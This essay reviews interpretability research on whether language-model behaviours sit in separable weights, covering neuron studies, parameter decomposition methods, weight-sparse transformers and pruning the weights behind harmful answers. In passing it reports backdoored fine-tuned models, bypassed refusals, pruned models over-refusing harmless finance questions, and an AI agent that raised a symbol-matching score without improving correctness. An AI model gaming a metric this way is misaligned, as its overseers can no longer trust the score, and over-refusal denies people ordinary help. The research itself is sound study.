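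### How far the neuron results go

A 2.9% rise in the loss is small for someone who wants to understand a model, but the strict definition of localization also covers weak effects. A developer who allows side effects of only 1% could not ignore the activations that Tigges and colleagues silenced. They also left the shared expert, a block that every token passes through, unchanged. Their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are counted, rather than 7.8%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

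The same post measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A behaviour that appears in a single output token may therefore depend on more neurons in a large model than in a small one, even if each neuron is easier to interpret.

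The 1% figure depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the neurons' contributions. The lens estimates how a change at one layer affects later output by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version. Such a lens will usually find a neuron's main contribution, but it could easily miss a weak second one.

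The choice of text also limits the Goodfire results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents were used and suggests harder ones, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that has one function on ordinary web text could have another on these inputs. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

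None of these objections revives the old view that most neurons were arbitrary mixtures. The better reply from the other side is that interference doesn't have to involve neurons. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from an input token to an output token through the stream. Both tokens are in the vocabulary, so a poor choice of features can't explain the result. Turner and colleagues give this as a reason to accept the result whatever one thinks the right units are.

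In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects well-trained models to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that the stream needs compression much more and that superposition in both places would produce too much noise. This position fits both sets of results.

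On this view, weights are less entangled than the geometry of the stream suggests. In the two-matrix layer from the beginning, each neuron has its own row of W₁ and column of W₂, which together hold 8,192 entries if the stream has 4,096 numbers. If the neuron has one job, all of these entries serve that job, even though each entry in the row multiplies a number that many features share. The neuron's threshold can filter out most of the interference from other features. Zeroing the neuron would then remove one job and very little else.

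### Sharing because the work is common

However, a neuron with a perfectly readable job can still serve more than one behaviour. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, that adds the token "John" to the output. It does so both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The two facts are unrelated, but stating either one requires the word "John", so the neuron's output weights serve both.

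If the model has one place where it produces "John", carries a digit or closes a bracket, every behaviour that includes that step will use the same weights. The Donkey Kong transistors in the Atari chip were shared in this way, since they performed binary operations that any game might use. This kind of sharing doesn't require superposition, and would occur even in a network with more dimensions than features and all feature directions perpendicular.

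Shared weights are harder to separate when two behaviours need the same computation than when the behaviours merely happen to overlap. If two unrelated features share a neuron only because the network lacks room, a larger network could give each its own. But separating two facts that share a neuron because both need the same output means storing that output twice.

The two uses may still be separable at the neuron's input, where it has to respond to both contexts. Suppose its row of input weights is (1, 1), the hacking context is (1, 0) and the Gospel context is (0, 1). Zeroing the first weight stops the neuron from responding to hacking and leaves its response to the Gospel at 1. But if the Gospel context is (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the hacking context, and the same edit reduces the Gospel response from 1.4 to 0.8. Superposition in the residual stream therefore makes shared uses of a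 neuron harder to separate, even when the neuron itself has only one function.

Olah and colleagues give an example in which both causes of sharing affect a single weight. A network must double each of two features but has only one dimension for both, so it stores them with opposite signs. A weight of 2 then doubles whichever feature is present. Assigning part of this weight to each feature would make no sense, because doubling either one uses the whole weight.

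Facts also use many neurons each. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.4 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 4, and the best wrong answer scores 1. Someone who wants the model to get the fact wrong has to zero eight of the ten, which brings the score down to 0.8. The effect on other facts of the same strength depends on how many of those eight neurons they use:

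| Neurons in common with the removed fact | Score of the other fact's right answer | Still ahead of a wrong answer at 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.2 | Barely |
| 8 | 0.8 | No |

The model still answers correctly on a fact that shares one neuron with the removed fact, so a test that only checks whether answers are right would show no side effect there. It fails only on facts that share most of the removed fact's concepts. Two of the original ten neurons also still favour the removed answer, so the removal is incomplete.

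New behaviours appear to use existing weights in the same way. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of the models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons already performed, so zeroing those neurons would remove their original functions along with the backdoor. Undoing the change that fine-tuning made to them would be better, but that requires a copy of the earlier model.

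### What is left of the overlap

Dar considers some overlap inevitable because of superposition. If Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows are right, few feed-forward neurons combine unrelated things, so this reason mostly doesn't apply to those neurons' weights. It still applies to the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The neuron studies don't cover the weight matrices in attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind, so how much unrelated behaviours share those weights is still unknown.

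Related behaviours overlap in any case, partly because they need some of the same computation and partly because they share the residual stream. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that small networks can give overlapping directions to features that tend to occur together, so that each feature strengthens the signal of the others. Such overlap is useful to the network, and removing one feature weakens the signal of the others.

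This changes where a developer should look for side effects. If unrelated features share weights at random, damage could appear anywhere, and only a very broad set of tests would find it. If features share weights mostly because they do some of the same work, the damage should fall mainly on behaviours that use the same concepts or steps as the targeted one. Those behaviours are easier to list in advance, although behaviours on different subjects can still share a step, as with the two facts about "John".

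A network with enough spare capacity could keep a separate copy of each step for each behaviour, so behaviours that use the same step don't have to share weights. Cammarata's larger image networks were slightly closer to this, with neurons for particular cars in place of a general car neuron. But a second copy of the same step doesn't lower the loss, so ordinary training doesn't favour one.

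## Would a unit other than the single weight remove the overlap?

Dar's definition counts the entries of weight matrices. An entry only connects one numbered position in a list of activations to another, and in parts of a transformer the numbering is arbitrary. Some of the sharing between behaviours could therefore come from the choice of unit. Researchers have tried replacing single entries with larger patterns of weights that each do one job. They have also tried keeping the entry as the unit and training models in which very few entries are non-zero.

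### The same function with different weights

An attention head compares tokens to determine which earlier ones to copy information from. It multiplies the stream at the current token by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream at an earlier token by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key. Suppose that the stream and the head both have two dimensions, that feature A is (1, 0) and feature B is (0, 1), and that both matrices are the identity. A token with feature A scores 1 against an earlier token with feature A and 0 against one with feature B, and tokens with feature B likewise match only each other. We can call these behaviours A-matching and B-matching.

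We can replace both matrices with one that turns any list by 45°, with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707). Every query and key then turns by the same angle, so their overlaps stay the same and the head produces the same scores on every input. If we also turn the stream by 45° and adjust the rest of the model to match, feature A becomes (0.707, 0.707), feature B becomes (−0.707, 0.707), and W_Q and W_K are the identity again.

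| Head's axes | Stream's axes | Entries zeroed in W_Q | A-matching | B-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Top left | 0 | 1 |
| Turned | Original | Top left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Turned | Original | Both in the left column | 0 | 1 |
| Turned | Turned | Top left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the versions compute the same function until an entry is zeroed. In the original, A-matching depends on a single entry of W_Q, which does nothing else. If the head's axes are rotated, it depends on two entries. If the stream is rotated as well, every non-zero entry contributes equally to both behaviours, so zeroing entries can't remove one behaviour without removing the other. An experimenter would therefore find perfect localization in the original and complete overlap in the last version.

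### Which axes can turn?

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so nothing in a basic attention head fixes its internal axes. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) mention this freedom as one reason repeated analyses of the same model can disagree. The directions they recovered inside the query and key matrices varied more from run to run than those in other matrices.

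Many models restrict this freedom to rotate the axes by using rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotating the axes within one pair still leaves every score unchanged, but mixing pairs that rotate at different speeds changes some scores. The matrices that determine what a head copies have only a weighted average over tokens between them, so their shared axes can be rotated freely.

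The ReLU in a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, so we can't rotate the axes without changing the layer's function. For example, the ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.414, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). We can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the function, but neither alters which weights belong to which neuron.

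The residual stream has no ReLU. Most models rescale it before each layer, and a common method, RMSNorm, divides the whole list of numbers by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm also multiplies each number by a constant, but we can move those constants into the next matrix. We can therefore rotate the stream's axes without changing the model's output if we also rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it.

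A whole neuron in a feed-forward layer is a better-defined unit than any of its weights. Each row of W₁, the layer's first matrix, belongs to a particular neuron whatever axes are used to describe the residual stream. The individual entries in the row depend on those axes, which could have been different.

Training may still favour some axes, because common optimizers such as Adam set a step size for each weight separately and so don't treat all directions alike. But behaviours won't necessarily line up with those axes.

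### Writing a matrix as a sum of components

A unit that doesn't depend on the axes has to be a pattern of weights. The simplest such pattern is a rank-one matrix, built from two lists u and v, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × vⱼ. This matrix measures how much of direction v is in the input and adds that amount of direction u to the output. If the axes turn, u and v turn with them, and the matrix still connects the same two features. The edit that subtracted v₂ from the three-direction layer removed a matrix of this kind.

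There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of such components, so the difficulty is choosing one that matches how the model works. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed three criteria in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). For example, they expect a single direction in the space of all weights to hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, even though that knowledge might involve neurons scattered over several layers. Removing that direction should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact.

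The method turned each of the three criteria into a loss. The faithfulness loss was the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered most on each input, ran the model with only those, and penalized any change in the output. The simplicity loss penalized components that spanned more directions or layers than necessary. In three small networks with known mechanisms, including the toy model of superposition, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

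The method took too much compute to use on much larger networks, because each component had as many weights as the network itself. It also required guessing in advance how many components each input would use. It estimated importance from gradients, which are unreliable for this, as the earlier example of a neuron with a gradient of zero showed.

### How far can a component be ablated?

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the gradients with a definition based on ablation. A component's causal importance, g, on a given input is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how far the component can be ablated without changing the output. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the component fully or partly. If g is 0.3, it should be possible to scale it down to 30% of its strength. If g is 1, the component is needed at full strength. Each component is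 now a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, which saves most of the memory.

Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so the method learns to predict it. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Small auxiliary networks predict g for every component on the current input.
2. Each component is multiplied by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The model runs with these scaled components in place of its weights, and a loss measures how far its output is from the original.
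4. Training adjusts the components and the auxiliary networks to reduce this loss.

A variant of the loss in the third step scales the components of only one layer at a time. Another loss keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights, and a fourth penalizes every g above zero, since otherwise the auxiliary networks could assign high importance to every component.

In the three-direction example, the random scaling rules out a decomposition with one component for each direction. The identity matrix has to return v₁, v₂ and v₃ unchanged, and these three components could do that if only the one matching the input were on. But components with a g of zero are sometimes on during training. If the component for v₂ is also on when the input is v₁, the layer returns (1.25, −0.433) instead of (1, 0), because the two directions overlap, and the loss penalizes this error. A pair of components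 that together make up the identity matrix avoids the penalty, but both have to stay on for almost every input.

The same thing happens in a trained network. Bushnaq and colleagues added an identity matrix to the middle of the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. The matrices before and after it each separated into five components, one per feature, but Vigouroux and Sharkey note that the identity matrix separated into two components that are always active. The features can have separate components in the outer matrices because the ReLU at the network's output discards enough interference. The identity matrix applies the same operation to all five features, so decomposition doesn't separate them.

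### A whole language model in 9,972 parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by Goodfire in May 2026, applied the idea to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. Random ablation seldom finds the most damaging combination of components to remove, so the new version, called VPD, also searches for it. VPD has five losses:

- a penalty on changes in the output under random ablation
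- the same penalty under the worst ablation that a short search can find
- a penalty on causal importance
- an extra penalty on components that are important on many inputs, which discourages merging unrelated ones
- a penalty on whatever part of the original weights the components leave out

The decomposition had room for 38,912 components and used 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 at each token, or 2.1%. Allowing VPD more components didn't increase the number it used, which suggests the count reflects something about the model.

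The next table gives the model's loss when components replace its weights, and how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each component scaled at random, as in training | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

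Together, the components describe the weights well. But when the model runs with only the components that VPD marks as necessary, it predicts text no better than it did an eighth of the way through training, so the others must also contribute a good deal to its predictions.

Longer searches find more damaging ablations. The change in the output, measured by KL divergence (zero if two sets of predictions are identical), rose from 0.83 after a 20-step search to 25 after 160 steps. Removing some combinations of "unnecessary" components can therefore ruin the output. The study argues that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable. That seems reasonable if the damage comes from thousands of tiny interference effects that the search has aligned in one direction. Such damage would matter less to someone who removes one component than to someone who removes hundreds.

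A component can also span more than one attention head. In the second layer, one query component and one key component together direct attention to the previous token in several heads, so a search for a single responsible head would have found only part of this behaviour. The two components do one recognizable job, but they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so nearly everything the model writes depends on that job.

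### Removing two memorized completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method (July 2026) decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large remainder. During training, the remainder may be ablated by any amount on the chosen inputs, so the components have to reproduce the output without it. The remainder stays on for all other text. This second condition matters for editing because, when they trained without that condition, the components still reproduced the chosen outputs, but removing them did heavy damage elsewhere.

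Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the method on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which a 12-layer model completes with "np" and "pd". It found 248 components. Some mattered for only one of the two completions, and removing these erased the completions while changing predictions on general text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most other predictions stayed almost the same. The swap is the more convincing result because training had optimized the components for ablation, not for rewiring.

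This is close to what Dar wants, judged by how small the side effects are. As they acknowledge, the target is also about as easy as possible, since each completion is a short memorized string.

Many components were still shared. In a smaller model, the decomposition for both lines had 77 components. Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed the model for each line separately. Of the 77 components, 18 matched ones that appeared only in the numpy decomposition, 19 matched ones that appeared only in the pandas decomposition, and 32 seemed to serve both. For a broader target, all the code in the web-styling language CSS, they found 1,638 components. Many of these were also active on other text, so they couldn't remove them all to delete only the model's knowledge of CSS. Instead they picked out components that seldom fire elsewhere, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these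 one at a time made the model worse at CSS and didn't change its performance on other languages.

Decomposition can also miss backups, because it uses as few components as possible. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned the same copying task twice, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. Their check found no sign of missed backups for numpy and pandas, but some sign of them for CSS.

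### How much of an edit reaches its target?

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) tested components in larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B. Its own method, ASPD, ties each component to a feature in the model's activations. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas VPD relies on the output of the whole model.

To compare the methods, they decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one or more of its features as targets, and deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on the targets. The localization score is the change in the target features as a share of the change in all features. Their main text describes it as the target change divided by the change in the other features, but the two values are almost equal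 because the share is small. They then divided each score by the score for deleting the same number of random components, so a ratio of 1 means selecting components by estimated effect localized the change no better than selecting them at random.

These are the results for a single target feature:

| Model | ASPD, ratio to random | ASPD, target's share | VPD, ratio to random | VPD, target's share |
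|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 4.0% | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 1.3% | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 5.3% | 0.9 | 2.0% |

With several targets at once, the ratios ranged from 1.8 to 11.1 for ASPD and from 0.4 to 0.9 for VPD.

ASPD clearly beats random deletion, but even in its best result, about 95% of the change falls on features other than the target. The target's share of the change was only 4.4% even where the ratio was 11.1. The score also covers only tokens on which a target feature is active, so it misses side effects in the rest of the text. Deletion could well cause some there, because ASPD uses a gate to switch each component on for certain tokens, but the edit subtracts the component from the weights regardless of its gate.

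Other aspects of the test may make the results look worse than they are. The scores average over edits that delete up to 50 components, far more than some targets probably need. A change in a closely related feature counts as a miss, and so does a change that later layers filter out before it reaches the output. Dar's definition concerns behaviour, which this test doesn't measure.

VPD's failure is also hard to interpret. On the two larger models, a language model that tried to spot which of five text examples didn't belong to a VPD component scored at or barely above chance. The decomposition had evidently gone wrong, so the test is little evidence of how well one can edit with good components. It does show that the success with numpy and pandas in a small model has not yet been repeated in models of a useful size.

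### Training with very few weights

The opposite remedy is to keep the single weight as the unit and allow the model only a few non-zero weights. Rotating the axes of a sparse matrix usually fills in its zeros. For example, the 2 × 2 identity has two non-zero entries, and multiplying it by a 45° rotation gives a matrix with four. Such a model therefore can't use arbitrary axes, so single weights become meaningful again.

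Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well.

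The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, each a single weight entry. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer forward. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. Tasks can therefore share a neuron without sharing entries, as in the example where Ana's neuron took part in 100 facts but each entry stored only one.

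That is promising for Dar's definition, but Gao and colleagues tested only whether the circuits are sufficient and necessary for their tasks, not whether removing them affects anything else. They also report that in more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several units that have other functions as well, though much less than in ordinary models.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined single weights without first choosing a task. They zeroed one weight at a time and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, each a small program, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A good rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's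 effect in the places it picked out, leave at most 25% for everywhere else, and apply to no more than half of the text. It also had to keep working on ten new samples.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

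The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. Some of the difference may arise because individual weights in ordinary models have effects too small to measure easily, but the sparse models still did better when the comparison was limited to weights with effects of similar size. The percentages are probably too low, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to properties such as whether a phrase names a person.

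One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The rules for some of these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so describing the weights individually separates the neuron's function more finely than describing the neuron as a whole would.

A weight that follows a simple rule can still serve more than one behaviour, as with the neuron for "John". Another weight in the code model matters almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from", but every behaviour that involves importing a Python library might depend on it. Most of the non-zero weights in both sparse models have no simple rule, at least on this test.

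Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of the extra computation comes from neurons that stop working during training and from a lack of software suited to sparse matrices, rather than from keeping behaviours apart. But they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones or to reach the level of the leading models. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits simpler, which fits the earlier argument that some sharing happens only because it saves capacity. They hadn't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

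### Has the overlap gone?

Sparse training can remove sharing that an ordinary model has because it changes the model itself, whereas decomposition changes only how the model is described. In the four-layer model, the 9,972 components are spread over 24 matrices, or about 416 per matrix. A rank-one component usually has a non-zero value at every position, so a typical entry is the sum of contributions from hundreds of components. Dar's wording refers to entries, so taken literally, it implies that those components overlap almost completely.

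This matters less for an editor than it might seem, because subtracting a component is as easy as zeroing an entry, and the numpy experiment shows that it can be very selective. Dar's definition could refer to components instead of single weights, but it might then be too easy to satisfy. If any pattern of weights can be a component, every behaviour has its own, namely the difference between the model's weights and those of a model edited to lack that behaviour. We would learn nothing about the original model by calling this difference a component.

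The requirements that components be simple, few and separately removable are meant to prevent this, but when they apply, components shared between behaviours reappear. The number of components also depends on which text the decomposition covers. The numpy and pandas lines involve 77 components if the small model is decomposed for those two lines alone, but at least 1,708 if it is decomposed for all text. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that components which always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. A merged component may look specific to numpy only because the analysis never had to separate it into parts that other behaviours use.

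Changing the unit removes overlap that exists only because of the choice of axes, as in the attention head with two matching behaviours. It can also separate features that share dimensions, if something later in the network filters out the interference. But it can't give two behaviours separate components for a step that they both use and the model performs only once, such as attending to the previous token.

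## How cleanly can a behaviour be cut out of a finished model?

Even when two behaviours share weights, a developer might be able to disable one by zeroing weights that matter a lot to it and little to the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried this on language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware or instructions for hurting someone, but people keep finding ways to bypass the refusals. The researchers tested whether the ability to write harmful answers depends on weights that the rest of the model can do without. They zeroed individual weights, so we can compare their results directly with Dar's definition.

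### Scoring every weight at once

With eight billion weights to test, Orgad and colleagues estimate the effect of each removal from the gradient. Let L be the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The score of a weight w is

score = w × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss for that weight. Setting w to zero changes it by −w. If the slope stayed the same all the way to zero, the loss would change by −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. So a negative score means that the harmful answer should become less likely without the weight. A positive score marks a weight that works against the answer, and the method leaves those weights alone.

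The −1 in the two-matrix layer from the beginning shows how rough the estimate can be. Its slope was 4, so its score is −4, and zeroing it should raise the loss by 4. Zeroing it actually moves the output from 7 to 9, further from the target of 6, and raises the loss from 1 to 9, twice the predicted increase. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because the slope gets steeper as the weight moves. The estimate should be better in a large model, where a single weight usually has much less influence. But the scores also ignore how removals combine, so they can miss a pair of weights that each compensate when the other is removed.

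The score comes from research on making networks smaller. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used a measure of this kind to choose which connections to keep before training a network. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the score as the absolute value of weight times gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change but not whether it would rise or fall.

Orgad and colleagues average each weight's signed scores over 412 harmful answers. A weight that scores −3 on one answer and +3 on another averages zero, so the highest-ranked weights tend to be those that contribute to many harmful answers rather than to the wording of one.

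### Sparing the weights that other behaviours need

A weight near the top of this ranking may be just as important for a harmless task, such as writing a recipe. The method therefore ranks the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers. This second ranking uses absolute values, because a large effect in either direction is a reason to leave a weight unchanged. The method then zeroes the weights that are at the top of the harmful ranking but not the benign one.

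Here is a made-up model with six weights:

| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Absolute score on benign answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 1 |
| B | −8 | 9 |
| C | −6 | 2 |
| D | −5 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 8 |
| F | +7 | 1 |

Suppose the harmful list consists of the four most negative scores, A to D. The result depends on how many weights the benign list protects:

| Protected weights | Zeroed weights | Estimated rise in loss on harmful answers | Sum of benign scores of zeroed weights |
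|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 28 | 19 |
| B | A, C, D | 20 | 10 |
| B, D, E | A, C | 15 | 3 |
| B, C, D, E | A | 9 | 1 |

Protecting B, D and E prevents most of the expected damage to benign answers, but it also gives up almost half of the expected effect on harmful ones. B, the second most important weight for harmful answers, stays in the model, so the subtraction makes the cut more selective but leaves in some of the weights responsible for the behaviour.

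The real lists suggest that sparing the weights on the benign list leaves most of the harmful list in place. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, the harmful list contained 0.004% of the weights, or about 320,000, and the benign list 0.07%, or about 5.6 million. Orgad and colleagues report zeroing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in this model. Excluding the benign list therefore apparently spared at least three-quarters of the harmful list. If the two rankings were unrelated, it would have spared about 0.07%. So most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers are also among those that matter most for ordinary ones.

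The study also finds that the sets of weights pruned for harmful answers barely overlap with a set chosen in the same way for trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful answers have weights of their own. But the comparison seems to use sets from which the method has already removed the weights important to ordinary instructions. Those weights are the most likely to overlap, so removing them may partly explain the result.

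### What the pruned models lost

For the main test, Orgad and colleagues took 150 harmful requests from a different dataset, covering malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations. They bypassed the models' refusals in several ways and had an automated classifier rate each answer from 0 to 1. An answer gets a high rating only if it complies and gives specific, relevant information.

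Pruning lowered the ratings in all three main models, but by very different amounts. Across five additional ways of bypassing refusals, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. Under the hardest condition in the main test, Llama's average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned versions of two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, scored 0.13 and 0.46. If the floor is zero, Llama kept about 52% of its original rating, far more than the study's phrase "surgical impairment" would suggest.

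The results were better on requests from the same source as the ones used to find the weights. On these, a setting that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points reduced the ratings by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the Qwen models, again with refusals bypassed. A developer who tested only on those requests would have expected a much cleaner removal.

A low rating can also mean several things. A pruned model usually refuses if it still can, but otherwise it often produces incoherent text, sometimes just repeating a letter.

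A sparse edit can change the form of a model's answers without changing what the model can do. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited a small mathematics model to raise a score that compares its solutions with reference solutions symbol by symbol. The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised the score by 24–32% on one type of differential equation. The share of correct solutions stayed the same, because the edits only brought the notation closer to that of the references.

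The side effects in Orgad and colleagues' models were modest on standard tests and much larger on some related tasks:

| Test | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Reasoning and language tests, average accuracy | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
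| Explaining why a request is harmful, 1–5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

On the first two rows, the side effects are between 6% and 8% of the original score, so a tolerance of 1% would rule out both models. The biggest loss in the study's general tests was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refuse too much. Some of the zeroed weights evidently help a model comply with requests of any kind.

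The damage is worst on harmless questions close to those the models have learned to refuse, and an average over seventeen standard benchmarks would not have shown it. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which some requests, such as those about insider trading, are harmful. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one now apologized first in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%, which neither had done before pruning.

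Related behaviours suffered most, as we would expect if behaviours share weights because they rely on some of the same computations. But a related behaviour can also survive. Both models could still explain what was wrong with a harmful request, though less well than before. Writing malware and explaining why it is dangerous must use much of the same knowledge, so the pruned weights probably matter more for producing the harmful answer than for storing the knowledge behind it.

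### Is it these weights in particular?

To check whether zeroing any 40,000 weights would disrupt harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues zeroed random sets that matched the pruned set in the number of weights taken from each matrix and in the sizes of those weights. This changed neither the harmfulness ratings nor the general test scores.

In another comparison, they left the originally pruned weights intact and zeroed the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, though by less, and in Llama it did more damage to instruction following. The ranking therefore helps identify which weights to remove, but the pruned set is incomplete because the next weights also contribute to the behaviour.

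The set isn't minimal either, at least in Llama. When Orgad and colleagues zeroed only the chosen weights in layers 2 to 17, half of the model, the average rating was 0.32, about the same as the 0.35 from zeroing the whole set. No group of eight consecutive layers came close to this effect, and in the two Qwen models even half of the layers weren't enough, so the function of the pruned weights is spread across layers.

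The weights seem to contribute to harmful answers in general. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the researchers had excluded requests that fell under both malware and the other category. The weights therefore behave more like a step that all these dangerous skills need than like a collection of separate skills.

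### When the method fails

The same procedure couldn't isolate factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights using answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned the highest-scoring ones, again sparing those needed for ordinary instructions. In all three models, every setting that reduced trivia accuracy also reduced harmful answers, roughly in proportion. They conclude that the method can't isolate every capability, and that facts may depend on general language machinery that everything else uses.

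That conclusion is plausible, but this test can't establish it. Useful instructions for a harmful act have to contain facts, and the classifier gives higher ratings to specific information, so a model that has lost its facts would get lower ratings even if the two behaviours shared no weights. A skill that needs little factual knowledge, such as sorting a list, would be a better comparison. This experiment also tried to remove the ability to recall facts at all, a far broader target than the 40 or fewer related facts in Bayazit and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2.

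How well harmful answers separate from other behaviours also depends on the model's training. Developers usually follow a model's initial training with alignment training, which teaches it to behave as they intend, including refusing harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues compared models with different amounts of it. For each, they looked for the largest reduction in harmful answers that cost at most ten percentage points of trivia accuracy, with refusals bypassed:

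| Model | Largest reduction |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 40% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example answers | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after also training to prefer better answers to worse ones | 94% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after a final stage of reinforcement learning | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% |

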